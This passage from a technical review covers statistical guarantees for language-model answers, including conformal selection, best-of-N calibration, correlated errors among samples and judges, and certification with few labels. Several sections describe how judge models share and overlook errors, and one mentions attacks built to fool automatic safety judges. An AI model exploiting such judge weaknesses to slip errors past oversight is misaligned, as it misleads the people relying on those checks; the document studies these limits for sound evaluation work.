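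Sun and colleagues no longer require group sizes to be independent of the observations in the groups, but they do require the sequence of group labels, which records each arrival's group, to be independent of all the data. The relaxation is smaller than it sounds, because the label sequence determines every group's size. Sampling from a prompt until a candidate passes still violates the requirement, because a failed candidate makes the next arrival come from the same prompt.

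### Calibrating the whole pipeline

A simpler repair is to use one example per prompt instead of one per candidate. The developer defines the pipeline as "draw N candidates, score them and return the top one", runs it on each labelled prompt, and records only the returned answer, its score and whether it is good. If the calibration prompts and the new prompts are exchangeable, so are these examples, however strongly the candidates for each prompt depend on one another.

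Conformal selection, exact binomial bounds and Learn then Test all apply to these examples without modification. The number of candidates can also depend on the prompt, because the stopping rule is now part of the pipeline. With 500 calibration prompts and N = 32, the developer generates 16,000 candidates but labels only 500.

The calibration holds only for the pipeline that produced it, so the old pass mark loses its guarantee if the developer raises N from 16 to 64, changes the reward model or samples at a different temperature. The developer can also certify only the answer the pipeline returns, so a chemist who wants ten promising molecules for one target needs either the e-value method or a pipeline that returns a set.

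The guarantee is an average over prompts. If 90% of the accepted answers come from easy prompts and are wrong 2% of the time, and the other 10% come from hard prompts and are wrong half the time, the selective error is 6.8%. That satisfies a 7% guarantee, but for a user who asks only hard questions, half of the accepted answers are wrong.

### Why no method can promise this for every prompt

A user would prefer a guarantee for the prompt at hand. Suppose a method guarantees that, on every prompt and for every possible distribution of the data, an accepted answer is wrong at most 10% of the time. Such a method can never accept an answer to a prompt that is missing from the calibration set. If the system is always wrong on that prompt, the method must reject every answer to meet the guarantee. The calibration data would look the same if the system were nearly always right on that prompt, so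 the method must reject every answer in that case too.

*The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) reviews a result that others had proved for numerical predictions. If a method's intervals have the stated coverage at every input, for every distribution, then their expected length must be infinite at almost every input. The exceptions are inputs that recur with positive probability. For example, a help desk that receives the same question hundreds of times a week can calibrate on that question alone.

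Weakening the guarantee doesn't help much. Barber and colleagues considered requiring 95% coverage within every subgroup that makes up at least 10% of the population. A developer can get this by demanding 99.5% coverage overall, since even if all the errors fell in one such subgroup, its error rate would be at most 0.5%/10%, or 5%. They proved that no method does essentially better than this crude approach. *Conditional predictive inference with $L^k$-coverage control* (2025) still describes the limits as fundamental.

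Useful guarantees are possible for a restricted collection of subgroups, such as prompts close to the new one by some fixed measure of similarity, but they become harder to obtain as the collection grows richer. Assumptions about the data can also help. For example, if error rates change smoothly between similar prompts, labelled examples from similar prompts are informative, but the guarantee then depends on the smoothness assumption. Drawing more unlabelled candidates for the prompt does not help, because they show only what the model tends to write, not whether it is right.

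### Pipelines that return a set

A pipeline can also return several answers with a guarantee that at least one is acceptable. Quach, Fisch and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Language Modeling*, built one that works as a loop:

1. Draw a response from the model.
2. Discard it if its estimated quality is too low or if it is too similar to a response already in the set. Otherwise add it.
3. Stop if the estimated confidence that the set contains an acceptable response is high enough, or if the sampling budget has run out. Otherwise draw again.

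Quach and colleagues use Learn then Test on labelled prompts to choose the loop's three thresholds, which govern quality, similarity and confidence. They count an error whenever the final set contains no acceptable response. With probability at least 1 − δ over the calibration sets, the chosen thresholds produce an error on at most a fraction ε of new prompts. Sampling until something passes would invalidate a candidate-level method, but this guarantee still holds because each run of the loop counts as one example.

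In Quach and colleagues' illustration, a model drafts reports on a chest X-ray. The first two drafts mention findings that aren't there, and the third is acceptable. A radiologist who receives all three still has to work out which one to use. The researchers therefore add a second calibrated step, which marks individual phrases likely to be correct on their own.

If the model never drew an acceptable answer to a prompt, no filter can select one. Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026) estimate this part of the error separately in *MiRD*. They tested Llama-3.1-8B on trivia questions and counted an answer as acceptable if it was similar enough to the reference. With a similarity threshold of 0.7, 13.5% of questions had no acceptable answer among five samples, and 7.6% had none among 20. Lowering the threshold to 0.5 reduced the figure for 20 samples to 0.4%, so the definition of "acceptable" had a larger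 effect than the extra sampling.

The bound on the total error also includes the risk that filtering removes every acceptable answer. Bounding that risk requires the extra assumption that the scores of the reference answers used for calibration behave like the scores of the best acceptable answers the model itself writes.

Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments*, ask a judge model to find the answer people prefer from a fixed pool of m candidates. For each calibration prompt, they record how highly the judge ranked the human favourite. With 199 prompts and a target of 90%, they take the 180th smallest of these ranks. If that rank is 3, the judge's top three candidates for a new prompt will include the human favourite with probability at least 90%. Each prompt and its m candidates form one unit, so dependence among the candidates again does not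 invalidate the guarantee. However, the favourite may still be a bad answer, because it is only the best in the pool.

A second step picks one answer from the shortlist or abstains. The combined guarantee is 81% if each step has a 10% error level and shortlist failures are no more common among prompts on which the judge is confident than among prompts overall. Li and colleagues checked the second condition on their data, but exchangeability doesn't imply it. If the shortlist misses the favourite on 10% of prompts and the second step picks an answer on 20% of prompts, in the worst case half of those answers come from shortlists without the favourite.

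### Searches in which candidates build on one another

Evolutionary search breaks the symmetry among candidates for the same prompt, so reordering them changes their joint distribution. The system scores a first generation of candidates, asks the model to modify the best ones, and repeats. Candidate 500 descends from earlier candidates that scored well, so it tends to score higher than candidate 5 and to share its ancestors' flaws. The symmetry also breaks when a model revises a program after reading its test results, or when a tree search extends only the most promising partial proofs.

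Lee and Ren's e-values do not cover searches that produce candidates by optimizing the score. Lee and Ren leave groups with an internal time order to future work and note that conformal methods do not directly apply without some form of symmetry. The e-BH rule itself would still be valid, but someone would have to find valid e-values for the candidates these searches produce.

Whole runs can serve as the units if there are enough of them. A developer could run the same evolutionary search on 200 programming tasks from one source, label the final program of each run, and calibrate on those 200 results. What happens inside a run then doesn't matter, but every run must start from the same state, and nothing may carry over between runs. If the system keeps a library of earlier solutions or trains on its own successes, run 200 comes from a different system than run 1. Several runs on one task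 form a group and count as one unit.

The number of runs also limits what the developer can claim. With n labelled runs, the smallest possible conformal p-value is 1/(n + 1), so certifying a single new run at the 5% level requires at least 19 labelled runs. An exact binomial bound that puts the error rate below 10% with 95% confidence requires 29 runs with no failures. A search that spends weeks on one open problem provides one run and no comparable labelled runs, so its developers have to check the result directly.

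## Measurements of how alike repeated model samples are

If a system draws ten answers to a prompt and all ten contain the same mistake, the last nine add nothing. Published correlations between repeated samples range from almost zero to above 0.9. The range is this wide because the low figures measure correlation with the prompt held fixed, while the high ones measure it across many prompts.

### Intraclass correlation and effective sample size

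If each sample is scored 1 when right and 0 when wrong, the intraclass correlation, ρ, is the correlation between the scores of two samples for the same randomly drawn prompt. At ρ = 0, one sample's score gives no information about the other's. At ρ = 1, the samples for a prompt are either all right or all wrong.

Correlation makes an average less precise. The variance of a sum of n samples consists of n variances and n(n − 1) covariances, and each covariance is ρ times a variance. The average therefore has 1 + (n − 1)ρ times the variance it would have with independent samples, so n samples are worth only

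effective sample size = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. Survey statisticians have used this formula since the 1960s, because interviewing five people in one household reveals less about a city than interviewing one person in each of five households. As n grows, the effective sample size approaches a ceiling of 1/ρ.

| Samples drawn | Worth at ρ = 0.1 | Worth at ρ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.82 | 1.05 |
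| 10 | 5.26 | 1.10 |
| 100 | 9.17 | 1.11 |
| 1,000 | 9.91 | 1.11 |
| No limit | 10 | 1.11 |

### Independent draws with a shared error

In the earlier example, a model was right 90% of the time on half of all prompts and 10% of the time on the other half. Its draws were independent given the prompt but correlated across prompts. In such cases, the correlation ρ equals the variance of the success rate across prompts divided by s(1 − s), where s is the average success rate. In the example, ρ is 0.16/0.25 = 0.64.

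*When More Sampling Hurts* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) measured both kinds of correlation in published logs. Some logs came from *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024), which used two sizes of Meta's Llama 3 model to draw 10,000 answers to each of 128 problems from GSM8K and 128 from MATH, a harder set. Across problems, ρ was between 0.41 and 0.61. Therefore, 10,000 answers to one problem were about as useful for estimating a model's accuracy on the whole benchmark as one answer to each of two problems.

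Another log held answers from a one-billion-parameter Llama model to the 500 MATH-500 problems, with five sessions of 256 answers for each problem. Across problems, ρ was 0.40. Within a problem, the success rate varied between sessions barely more than chance predicts, giving a correlation of 0.0007. Each draw starts afresh from the same prompt, so independent sampling should produce a value near zero.

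The same split appears in numerical estimates. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, asked 15 open-weight models 529 questions that call for a rough numerical estimate. They collected 2.5 million answers from teams of up to 30 copies of one model and measured each error in powers of ten. Across questions, errors had a correlation of 0.91 between two answers from the same model and 0.59 between answers from different models. After they subtracted the model's average error on each question, the correlation between answers from the same team was between −0.01 and 0.03.

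Averaging 30 answers reduced the error by a median of 1.7% compared with a single answer, because averaging does not remove the error that the answers share. If the answers had been centred on the truth for each question, the reduction would have been 74% to 79%. Three rounds of debate among the copies brought their answers closer together, cutting the spread within teams by 93%, but left the shared error essentially unchanged.

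Real dependence between samples for the same question can still arise. Some of the runs used different versions of the prompt, and all members of a team received the same version. When Fortuna and Bertalanič did not adjust for the run, the correlation between teammates on the same question reached 0.65 for one model. Samples that continue from one shared opening would be dependent in the same way.

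### Producing a right answer and picking it

Because repeated samples differ, taking more of them makes it more likely that at least one is right. Brown and colleagues tested the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 on MATH and found at least one right answer for 82.9% of problems with 100 samples and for 98.4% with 10,000. When they selected an answer by majority vote or with a reward model, the largest improvement from any method over the same range was from 40.5% to 41.4%.

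With many samples, a vote is right only on the problems where the model's most common answer is right. In the logs that Bay and Yearick analysed, the share of such problems can be far below the share with a right answer somewhere in the pool:

| Model and benchmark | Some sample is right | Most common answer is right |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 70 billion parameters, GSM8K | 100% | 97% |
| Llama 3, 8 billion parameters, GSM8K | 100% | 87% |
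| Llama 3.2, 1 billion parameters, MATH-500 | 88% | 45% |

In the last row, the vote's accuracy barely changed after 64 samples. These are small or old models, and the gap is narrower for the stronger ones.

More votes can also make the answer to a particular problem less likely to be correct. Bahuguna (2026), in *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, drew 64 answers to each of the 198 problems in GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options. Compared with a single answer, voting lowered expected accuracy on 56.6% of the problems for Qwen2.5-7B and on 65.7% for Llama-3-8B. Average accuracy still rose, from 34.2% to 36.9% for Qwen and from 27.3% to 31.3% for Llama, because the losses tend to be smaller than the gains. If the right answer comes up 20% of the time and another answer is more common, voting can lower accuracy on that problem by at most 20 percentage points,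 but if the right answer is the most common, at 40%, voting can raise accuracy by up to 60 points.

Voting works best when wrong answers differ from one another. In the MATH-500 log, the right answer made up more than half of the samples on only 20% of problems, but it was the most common answer on 45% because the wrong answers varied. The wrong answers of newer models that reason at length before answering may vary less. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, tested two Qwen3 models with their reasoning mode on and off, which kept each model's weights the same. In all ten comparisons, two wrong answers to the same problem were more likely to match with reasoning on. For the 32-billion-parameter model on MATH-500, the probability of a match rose from 30% to 49%.

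Reasoning also reduced the average share of problems on which fewer than half of the samples were right, from 37% to 14%. On MATH-500, voting over eight samples removed about a quarter of the errors for both reasoning and non-reasoning models. Althoubi also tried weighting the votes by confidence signals, in 280 combinations of method, model and benchmark, and none was significantly better than a plain vote.

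A reliable checker makes voting unnecessary. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software issues with tests, Brown and colleagues counted an issue as solved if any sample passed the tests. The share solved rose from 15.9% with one sample to 56% with 250. Most questions have no such checker, and developers often use another model as the judge.

### Repeated ratings from one judge

A developer might ask a judge model to rate the same answer ten times and trust the majority. Zhang and Martinez (2026), in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, measured how much the extra ratings add. Seven open-weight models with 1 to 32 billion parameters judged whether answers matched a reference, using 150 items from the VerifyBench benchmark and 100 from a harder version. Each model rated each item ten times under each of three prompts, for 52,500 ratings in all. The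 researchers calculated the correlation between repeated ratings separately for right and wrong answers, so that the difference between the two groups would not inflate it.

On the easier items, the correlation between a judge's repeated ratings (ρ) was between 0.50 and 0.93, so ten ratings were equivalent to between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ones. For the judge whose ratings were least correlated under the benchmark's own prompt, going from ten ratings to twenty raised the effective number from 1.81 to 1.89, and no number of ratings could raise it above 1.99.

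Suppose a judge approves 10% of wrong answers and the correlation ρ between its repeated ratings of the same answer is 0.8. If the ratings were independent, requiring two approvals would let through 1% of wrong answers. At this correlation, a wrong answer that passes once passes again 82% of the time, so requiring a second approval reduces false approvals only from 10% to 8.2%. Averaging more ratings would remove little of this judge's error, because most of it is systematic.

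Treating repeated ratings as independent also makes a judge look better than it is. Some statistical models estimate a judge's error rate without labels, using the pattern of its ratings and assuming that its errors are independent given the truth. Ten approvals of a wrong answer then count as strong evidence that the answer is right. Zhang and Martinez fitted such a model in 42 settings, and it underestimated the judge's total error rate every time. Its nominal 95% intervals for the rate of false approvals never contained the rate calculated from human labels. When the model included a parameter for the correlation, the intervals contained that rate in 19 of 21 settings on the easier items and 12 of 21 on the harder ones.

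When judges barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones, having people label 5% of the items (five to seven of them) cut the average error in the estimated share of right answers from 28.6 percentage points to 3.0. The labelled items had nearly the same mix of right and wrong answers as the full sample, so a simple random sample would probably have helped less. The labels did not improve the ranking of the unlabelled answers, because they add no information about each one beyond the judge's ratings.

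### Errors shared by different models

Using several models should help if they make different mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, tested whether they do, using answers to multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards. On one, with 71 models, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked at random among the wrong options. On the other, with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company made more similar errors, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

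Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, reached a similar conclusion with a measure that subtracts the agreement expected from two independent models of the same accuracy. They also found that judge models gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own. Qwen2.5-72B approved 71% of answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B and 67% of answers from Llama-3.1-70B, although Qwen2.5-7B had scored 41% on a multiple-choice version of the same questions and Llama-3.1-70B had scored 51%. A best-of-N system whose judge resembles the model that writes the answers therefore risks approving mistakes the two share.

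Panels of judges have less correlated errors than repeated calls to one judge, but the correlation is still substantial. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Across 1,000 items, the average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.39, which made the nine judges equivalent to 2.18 independent ones. The panel's vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge. All nine judges gave the same verdict on 319 items and were right on 90.9% of them, whereas independent judges with the same accuracy would have been right on virtually all of them. The correct label was the majority view of 100 people, and a third of the items were those people disagreed on most, so some of the shared errors may be defensible readings.

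In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026), ten judges had an average error correlation of 0.21 and provided about as much evidence as 3.5 independent ones. Errors were more strongly correlated among the most accurate judges, including those from different companies. In up to 28% of comparisons between systems, one system was significantly better only if the analysis ignored the shared errors.

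Pools of different models also produce correct answers more often than they select them. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), 98.4% of the questions were answered correctly by at least one of 15 models, but the models' majority vote was right on only 84.3%, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. On average, the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time.

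Mixing models can still help a little. Fortuna and Bertalanič found that teams of five different models with similar accuracy had 6.6% less error than teams of copies of those models, but none of 4,928 mixtures was significantly better than the best team of copies. *Best-of-∞* (Komiyama, Oba and Oyamada, 2025) estimated the accuracy of voting with unlimited samples on the 2025 AIME problems. The estimates were 90.0% for GPT-OSS-20B and 73.0% for a weaker model, and a weighted mixture of the two reached 93.3%. The set has 30 problems, so the mixture's gain over the better model is equivalent to one problem.

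### Labelled prompts and labelled samples

A developer with a fixed number of labels gets more information by spreading them over more prompts. If ρ is 0.5, which is typical of the mathematics logs, and the developer labels 200 answers, one answer to each of 200 prompts gives 200 independent observations. Ten answers to each of 20 prompts are equivalent to only about 36 independent observations, and 200 answers to a single prompt are equivalent to about two. Treating the ten answers per prompt as independent would make the standard error 2.3 times too small, so an error bound based on it could certify a system that misses its target.

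The trade-off changes if most of the budget goes to writing a reference answer for each prompt and a program can then grade any number of samples against it. Extra samples use little of the budget, but at ρ = 0.5 even an unlimited number of them gives at most twice as much information per prompt as a single sample. Bay and Yearick recommend taking about 1/ρ samples per prompt, which is two here, and spending the rest of the budget on more prompts.

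Extra samples help more when a developer compares two models or two prompts on the same questions. A question that is hard for both lowers both scores, so its difficulty largely cancels out when one score is subtracted from the other, and much of the remaining noise comes from the random sampling of answers. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, found that this sampling noise was usually larger than the noise from the choice of questions. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, the difference between two typical models must be about 8 percentage points to be statistically significant with one sample per problem, but only 2 to 4 points after averaging over many samples.

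## Experiments on how many answers a guarantee accepts and how many labels it needs

A rule that accepts nothing never exceeds its error bound, so experiments have to report how many answers a method accepts as well as how many of those are wrong. Existing methods can accept a large share of a model's answers when they have several hundred labels and a score that separates right answers from wrong ones well, but they often accept nothing when they have about a hundred labels and a weaker score.

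### Conformal Alignment on trivia questions and X-ray reports

Gui and colleagues tested Conformal Alignment on two language models that are now old, OPT-13B and LLaMA-2-13B-chat. In each of 500 runs, the method chose from a batch of 500 trivia answers. The researchers tried totals of 100, 500 and 2,000 labels. They used 70% of the labels for tuning and training the predictor that scores the answers, leaving 30, 150 or 600 for calibration.

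The average share of bad answers among those accepted stayed at or below its target for targets from 5% to 95%. About a quarter of LLaMA's answers were wrong. At a 5% target, the method accepted up to half of the right ones, or roughly 40% of all answers. About half of OPT's answers were wrong, and the method accepted almost none of OPT's answers at the same target. Extra labels made the results less variable and slightly raised the number of accepted answers, mostly at strict targets. Gui and colleagues concluded that about 500 labels were enough.

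The Conformal Alignment paper compared its method with a simple rule that needs no calibration. The rule has the model estimate the probability that its answer is true, and accepts the answer if that estimate is at least one minus the target error share. The model was overconfident, so the rule's error share exceeded the target. The rule also accepted fewer right answers and more wrong ones than Conformal Alignment did. Agreement between repeated answers, measured by how many words they share, predicted correctness better than the model's stated probability.

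On chest X-rays, the share of errors again stayed within its target, but the method found fewer of the good reports. The task is harder, and the researchers had fine-tuned the report-writing model on only 43,300 examples.

Some of the answers counted as errors were correct but mislabeled. For example, LLaMA was asked which club Sally Bowles works at in the film *Cabaret*, and it answered "Kit Kat Klub". The automatic check marked this wrong because the words didn't match the reference answer, "KitKat". The answer's score was above the cutoff, so the method accepted it, and it counted as a false discovery.

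All of these tests used complete batches. When answers arrive one at a time, rerunning conformal selection after each arrival can withdraw an answer it accepted earlier. For example, at a target of 10% it accepts a first answer with a p-value of 0.1, then accepts neither answer if the second has a p-value of 0.2. *Online Conformal Selection with Accept-to-Reject Changes* (Liu, Xi and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by giving each arrival a fixed share of the target, with shares that shrink over time and sum to at most one. The paper repeats the LLaMA trivia experiment with 400 training and 400 calibration labels. The average error share was below its target after 50, 100, 150 and 200 answers.

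### Selective question answering

Other researchers have set one cutoff and left it in place, which calls for a bound on the selective error. Dong and Shinnou (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees*, did this for seven models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. They scored each answer by how far ten sampled answers to the same question agreed in meaning. They then split each dataset in half at random 100 times, calibrated on one half and measured the error on the other. These are their results on trivia questions for a 5% target, using the exact binomial (Clopper–Pearson) bound:

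| Model | Wrong answers overall | Splits with a certified cutoff | Answers accepted | Error among accepted answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 16.3% | 66 of 100 | 24% | 3.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.5% | 96 of 100 | 39% | 3.7% |
| OpenChat-3.5 | 11.8% | 100 of 100 | 67% | 3.9% |
| Vicuna-7B | 16.9% | 1 of 100 | 30% | 5.7% |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 11.5% | 100 of 100 | 72% | 4.2% |
| Vicuna-13B | 11.6% | 100 of 100 | 57% | 3.7% |
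| Qwen2.5-14B | 8.8% | 100 of 100 | 62% | 4.0% |

The last two columns show averages over the splits with a certified cutoff. At a 10% target, every model got a cutoff in every split, and the method accepted between 52% and nearly 100% of the answers. The 20% and 25% targets were not informative on this dataset because every model's error rate was already below 20%.

The choice of bound made a large difference. With Hoeffding's inequality, a simpler and looser bound, six of the seven models never got a cutoff at the 5% target, because it requires many more accepted answers. Even if none of the accepted calibration answers is wrong, 90% confidence that the selective error is at most 5% requires 461 accepted answers with Hoeffding's inequality, compared with 45 with the exact bound.

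Dong and Shinnou's theorem divides the allowed risk δ among the cutoffs on a list fixed in advance. In the experiments they instead tested every observed score as a cutoff at the full δ and kept the most lenient one that passed. The theorem doesn't cover that procedure, so the low error rates in the table are only empirical evidence for it.

Lin and Dong (2026), in *Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering*, measured the effect of the number of labels. Their method's guarantee holds only in the limit of infinitely many calibration examples. They tested it on CoQA, a set of questions about short passages, with a target error rate of 15%. The two models they used were wrong about 30% of the time. With 100 calibration labels, the method accepted 31% of the answers, and the error on the test questions exceeded the target in 26% of random splits. With 1,500 labels, it accepted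 48%, and the error exceeded the target in 12% of splits. The exact binomial bound was more conservative. With 1,000 labels, it accepted 35% of one model's answers and 43% of the other's, and the error exceeded the target in 2% to 3% of splits.

Stricter targets reduced the share of answers accepted here too. At a 5% target with 1,000 labels, Lin and Dong's method accepted only 12% of the answers, and in 16% of splits it found no usable cutoff.

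Their results on a second dataset, of medical exam questions, can't all be right. For one model, one rule accepted 47.8% of the answers, and 11.9% of those were wrong. Another rule used the same scores to accept 50%, and 19.1% of those were wrong. For both results to be right, the additional 2.2% of answers would have to include wrong answers equal to 3.9% of all answers.

### Auditing without a calibration set

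An operator who can call on an expert at any time may not need a calibration set. In *Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing*, Gibbs, Tibshirani and colleagues (2026) send every answer that scores below a moving threshold to an expert, who corrects any mistakes. They also send a small random sample of the other answers. The threshold rises when a random check finds an error, and falls slightly when an expert finds an error in an answer that scored below it, because the system would have caught that error anyway.

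This controls the share of the system's errors that no expert sees. The guarantee holds without assumptions about the data or the scores, even if the questions change over time. In the simplest version, the gap between the actual share and the target is at most (1/η + 1/γ) divided by the expected number of errors, where η sets the size of the threshold's steps and γ is the rate of random checks. With η = 0.05 and γ = 0.1, the gap is at most 3 percentage points once the expected number of errors reaches 1,000.

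Gibbs and colleagues tried three versions of the method on safety screening, interview annotation and data labelling. In one test, GPT-5.4 judged eight times whether another model had complied with a harmful request, and the score was the share of "safe" votes. On a benchmark of 7,040 responses, the share of missed errors was close to the target. On a smaller benchmark of 1,361 responses, which included attacks designed to fool automatic judges, two of the three versions missed slightly more errors than the target allowed.

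A low share of missed errors doesn't imply a low selective error. An operator who sends a random 80% of answers to experts will miss only 20% of the errors, but the unchecked answers will be wrong as often as the rest. The method suits an operator who wants to find most of the system's mistakes and can pay for checks indefinitely. A user who wants to know how often an unchecked answer is wrong needs one of the other guarantees.

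### The certification floor

Balaji (2026), in *Certified by Abstention*, tested the guarantees with few labels, as when each one takes an expert's time. Seven open-weight models with 0.8 to 8 billion parameters solved GSM8K problems, and their accuracy ranged from 33% to 91%. Depending on the model, 67 to 158 problems were available for calibration. Each calibration set used one solution per problem, so the exchangeability condition held. (Balaji tested best-of-N winners and changed tasks separately.)

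The scores came from five verifier signals. The first summarised the probabilities that the model gave to the words it wrote. The second and third decoded the model's internal states into words at each step of the solution, and the fourth compared the written steps with one another. The fifth was a probe, a simple classifier that reads the internal states directly.

The standard certificate in these tests is an exact binomial bound with a Bonferroni correction for the number of cutoffs tested, G. It can't certify anything below a minimum number of accepted calibration answers. Suppose the true selective error at some cutoff is exactly α. The chance that m accepted answers are all right is then (1 − α)^m. With G cutoffs, each test has to pass at level δ/G, so even a perfect record is enough only if

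(1 − α)^m ≤ δ/G.

Taking logarithms and solving for m gives

m ≥ log(G/δ) / (−log(1 − α)).

Balaji calls this number, rounded up, the certification floor. For α = δ = 0.1 and G = 20, it is 51. At a 5% target it is 104, which exceeds the size of the whole calibration set for four of the seven models.

The floor is the number of accepted answers needed when none of them are wrong, and any error raises the number needed. If 5% of the accepted answers are wrong, certifying a 10% target with 20 cutoffs takes about 195 accepted answers.

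Qwen3-8B was wrong about 9% of the time, so its 74 calibration problems included about seven errors. To certify an error rate of at most 9%, the 58 highest-scoring answers all had to be correct, even though accepting every answer would have given about the same error rate. The standard certificate certified that limit in at most 5% of the random calibration sets, depending on the signal.

Balaji also set a harder target for each model, three quarters of its overall error rate, and tested the three main signals on all seven models. In 15 of the 21 combinations, the firing probability (the chance that the calibration set yields any certificate) was 10% or less. The average acceptance rate was 5%. The procedure usually accepted nothing, but when it did issue a certificate, it tended to accept a large share of the answers.

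A better formula for the bound won't help much, because the binomial test is already the most powerful non-randomised test for a fixed cutoff. In Balaji's comparison, two popular alternatives accepted fewer answers in every combination. The Bonferroni correction is easier to improve on. Fixing a single cutoff in advance makes the correction unnecessary and lowers the minimum number of labels for a 10% target from 51 to 22.

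### Why conformal selection accepts many answers or none

Conformal selection also has a minimum number of answers it can accept, because its p-values are coarse. Suppose the calibration set contains 25 bad answers and the p-value divides by the number of bad answers plus one. A new answer that outscores all 25 gets the smallest possible p-value, 1/26, or about 0.038. In a batch of 100 with a target of 10%, the Benjamini–Hochberg limit for the k-th smallest p-value is 0.001k, which first reaches 1/26 at k = 39. The rule therefore accepts either no answers or at least 39, and it accepts at least 39 whenever that many new answers outscore every bad calibration answer.

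In general, the rule accepts either nothing or at least

m / (α × (number of bad calibration answers + 1))

of the m new answers. Balaji points out that this punishes accurate models. They make fewer errors, so the calibration set contains fewer bad answers and the minimum rises. A useful target is also stricter for an accurate model, which raises the minimum again.

This penalty depends on the divisor. Conformal Alignment divides by the total number of calibration answers plus one, so its minimum is m / (α × (number of calibration answers + 1)) and doesn't rise when the model makes fewer errors. If the 25 bad answers are part of a calibration set of 250, the smallest p-value is 1/251 and the rule can accept as few as four answers.

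The divisor also explains much of Balaji's result for conformal selection. With the target set to each model's overall error rate, the method accepted nothing in 74% of trials on average. As the earlier comparison of the two divisors showed, dividing by only the bad answers makes the target stricter than its nominal value. The 4-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model was wrong 16% of the time and had about 23 errors among 154 calibration answers, so its nominal 16% target is about as strict as a 2.5% target with the larger divisor. For Qwen3-8B, the nominal 9% target is about as strict as a 1% target. With the larger divisor, the rule would accept nearly everything at a target equal to the overall error rate. The 74% figure therefore shows how strict the smaller divisor is when errors are few, and is weak evidence of how Conformal Alignment would do at the same nominal target.

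When labels are very scarce, Conformal Alignment must still accept many answers or none. For Gui and colleagues' batches of 500 and a 5% target, the minimum is 17 accepted answers with 600 calibration labels, 67 with 150, and 323 with 30. The method accepted only about 200 answers from LLaMA at its best, which is fewer than the minimum with 30 labels. These higher minimums probably contribute to the greater variability they saw with small label sets.

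### Valid certificates that are mostly wrong

Suppose 100 teams each draw a calibration set and run a procedure with δ = 0.1. The guarantee allows about 10 of them to receive a false certificate. If the procedure usually abstains and only 12 teams receive any certificate, 10 of those 12 can be false without violating the guarantee. In general,

probability that an issued certificate is false ≤ δ / firing probability.

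When the firing probability is at or below δ, this bound is useless, because every certificate the procedure issues could be false. Balaji calls this validity by abstention. It is easy to miss because papers tend to report average acceptance rates, or average errors that count an empty selection as zero.

It's hard to tell from a small test set whether a particular certificate is false, so Balaji simulated scores whose true selective error is known. AUC measures the quality of a score. It is the chance that a random right answer scores higher than a random wrong one, so it is 0.5 for a useless score and 1 for a perfect one. Each row below shows results for the standard certificate with 20 cutoffs on 20,000 simulated calibration sets.

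| Wrong answers overall | AUC | Calibration labels | Target error | Sets that yield a certificate | Share of certificates that are false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16% | 0.82 | 154 | 12% | 56% | 0.3% |
| 16% | 0.71 | 154 | 12% | 11% | 1.6% |
| 16% | 0.71 | 154 | 8% | 0.5% | 52% |
| 22% | 0.76 | 78 | 11% | 0.4% | 69% |

The procedure is valid in every row. It issued a false certificate for at most 0.3% of all calibration sets, a total that includes the sets that yielded no certificate. But in the last row, a team that got a certificate would probably have a false one.

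Most of the false certificates missed the target by a small margin. Their median true error was 4% to 12% above the target in relative terms, so with a target of 11%, the true error would typically be about 12%. In a more extreme setting, the procedure issued only two certificates in 20,000 attempts, and both were false, with true errors more than one and a half times the target.

Dong and Shinnou's trivia results appear to contain a real example. Vicuna-7B got a cutoff in only one of 100 splits, and its error on the test half was 5.7%, above the 5% target. On multiple-choice questions, Vicuna-13B got a cutoff in 14 splits, with an average error of 5.5%. On each dataset, every model that got a cutoff at this target in more than half of the splits had an average error below 5%.

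A developer who tries one score once will rarely have this problem, because the usual outcome is no certificate. The risk is larger for a developer who tries dozens of scores or models and deploys the first one that gets a certificate, because this is another search with no correction for the number of attempts.

### Starting the tests at the floor

Fixed-sequence testing avoids the Bonferroni correction, but starting with the strictest cutoff wastes this advantage. If only nine calibration answers clear that cutoff, the test fails for any target error rate below about 23%, even if all nine are correct, and the procedure stops before trying looser cutoffs.

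Balaji's repair, FS-floor, starts further along:

1. Take the list of cutoffs from the training data, so that it doesn't depend on the calibration labels.
2. Skip every cutoff that should accept too few calibration answers to pass. The starting point is one to four times the floor for a single test.
3. Test the remaining cutoffs from strict to lenient, each with the exact binomial test at the full δ.
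4. Stop at the first failure and use the last cutoff that passed.

Starting exactly at the floor works badly because a single error among the accepted answers then ends the procedure. Balaji therefore chooses the multiple by simulation before looking at the calibration labels. The order of the tests is then fixed in advance, so the guarantee holds no matter how poor the simulation is.

FS-floor accepted more answers than the standard certificate in all 21 combinations of model and signal. When the target was three quarters of the overall error rate, FS-floor raised the average acceptance rate from 5% to 16% and the average firing probability from 10% to 28%. The number of combinations with a firing probability of 10% or less fell from 15 to 4. When the target was half the overall error rate, FS-floor still accepted only 3% of answers on average.

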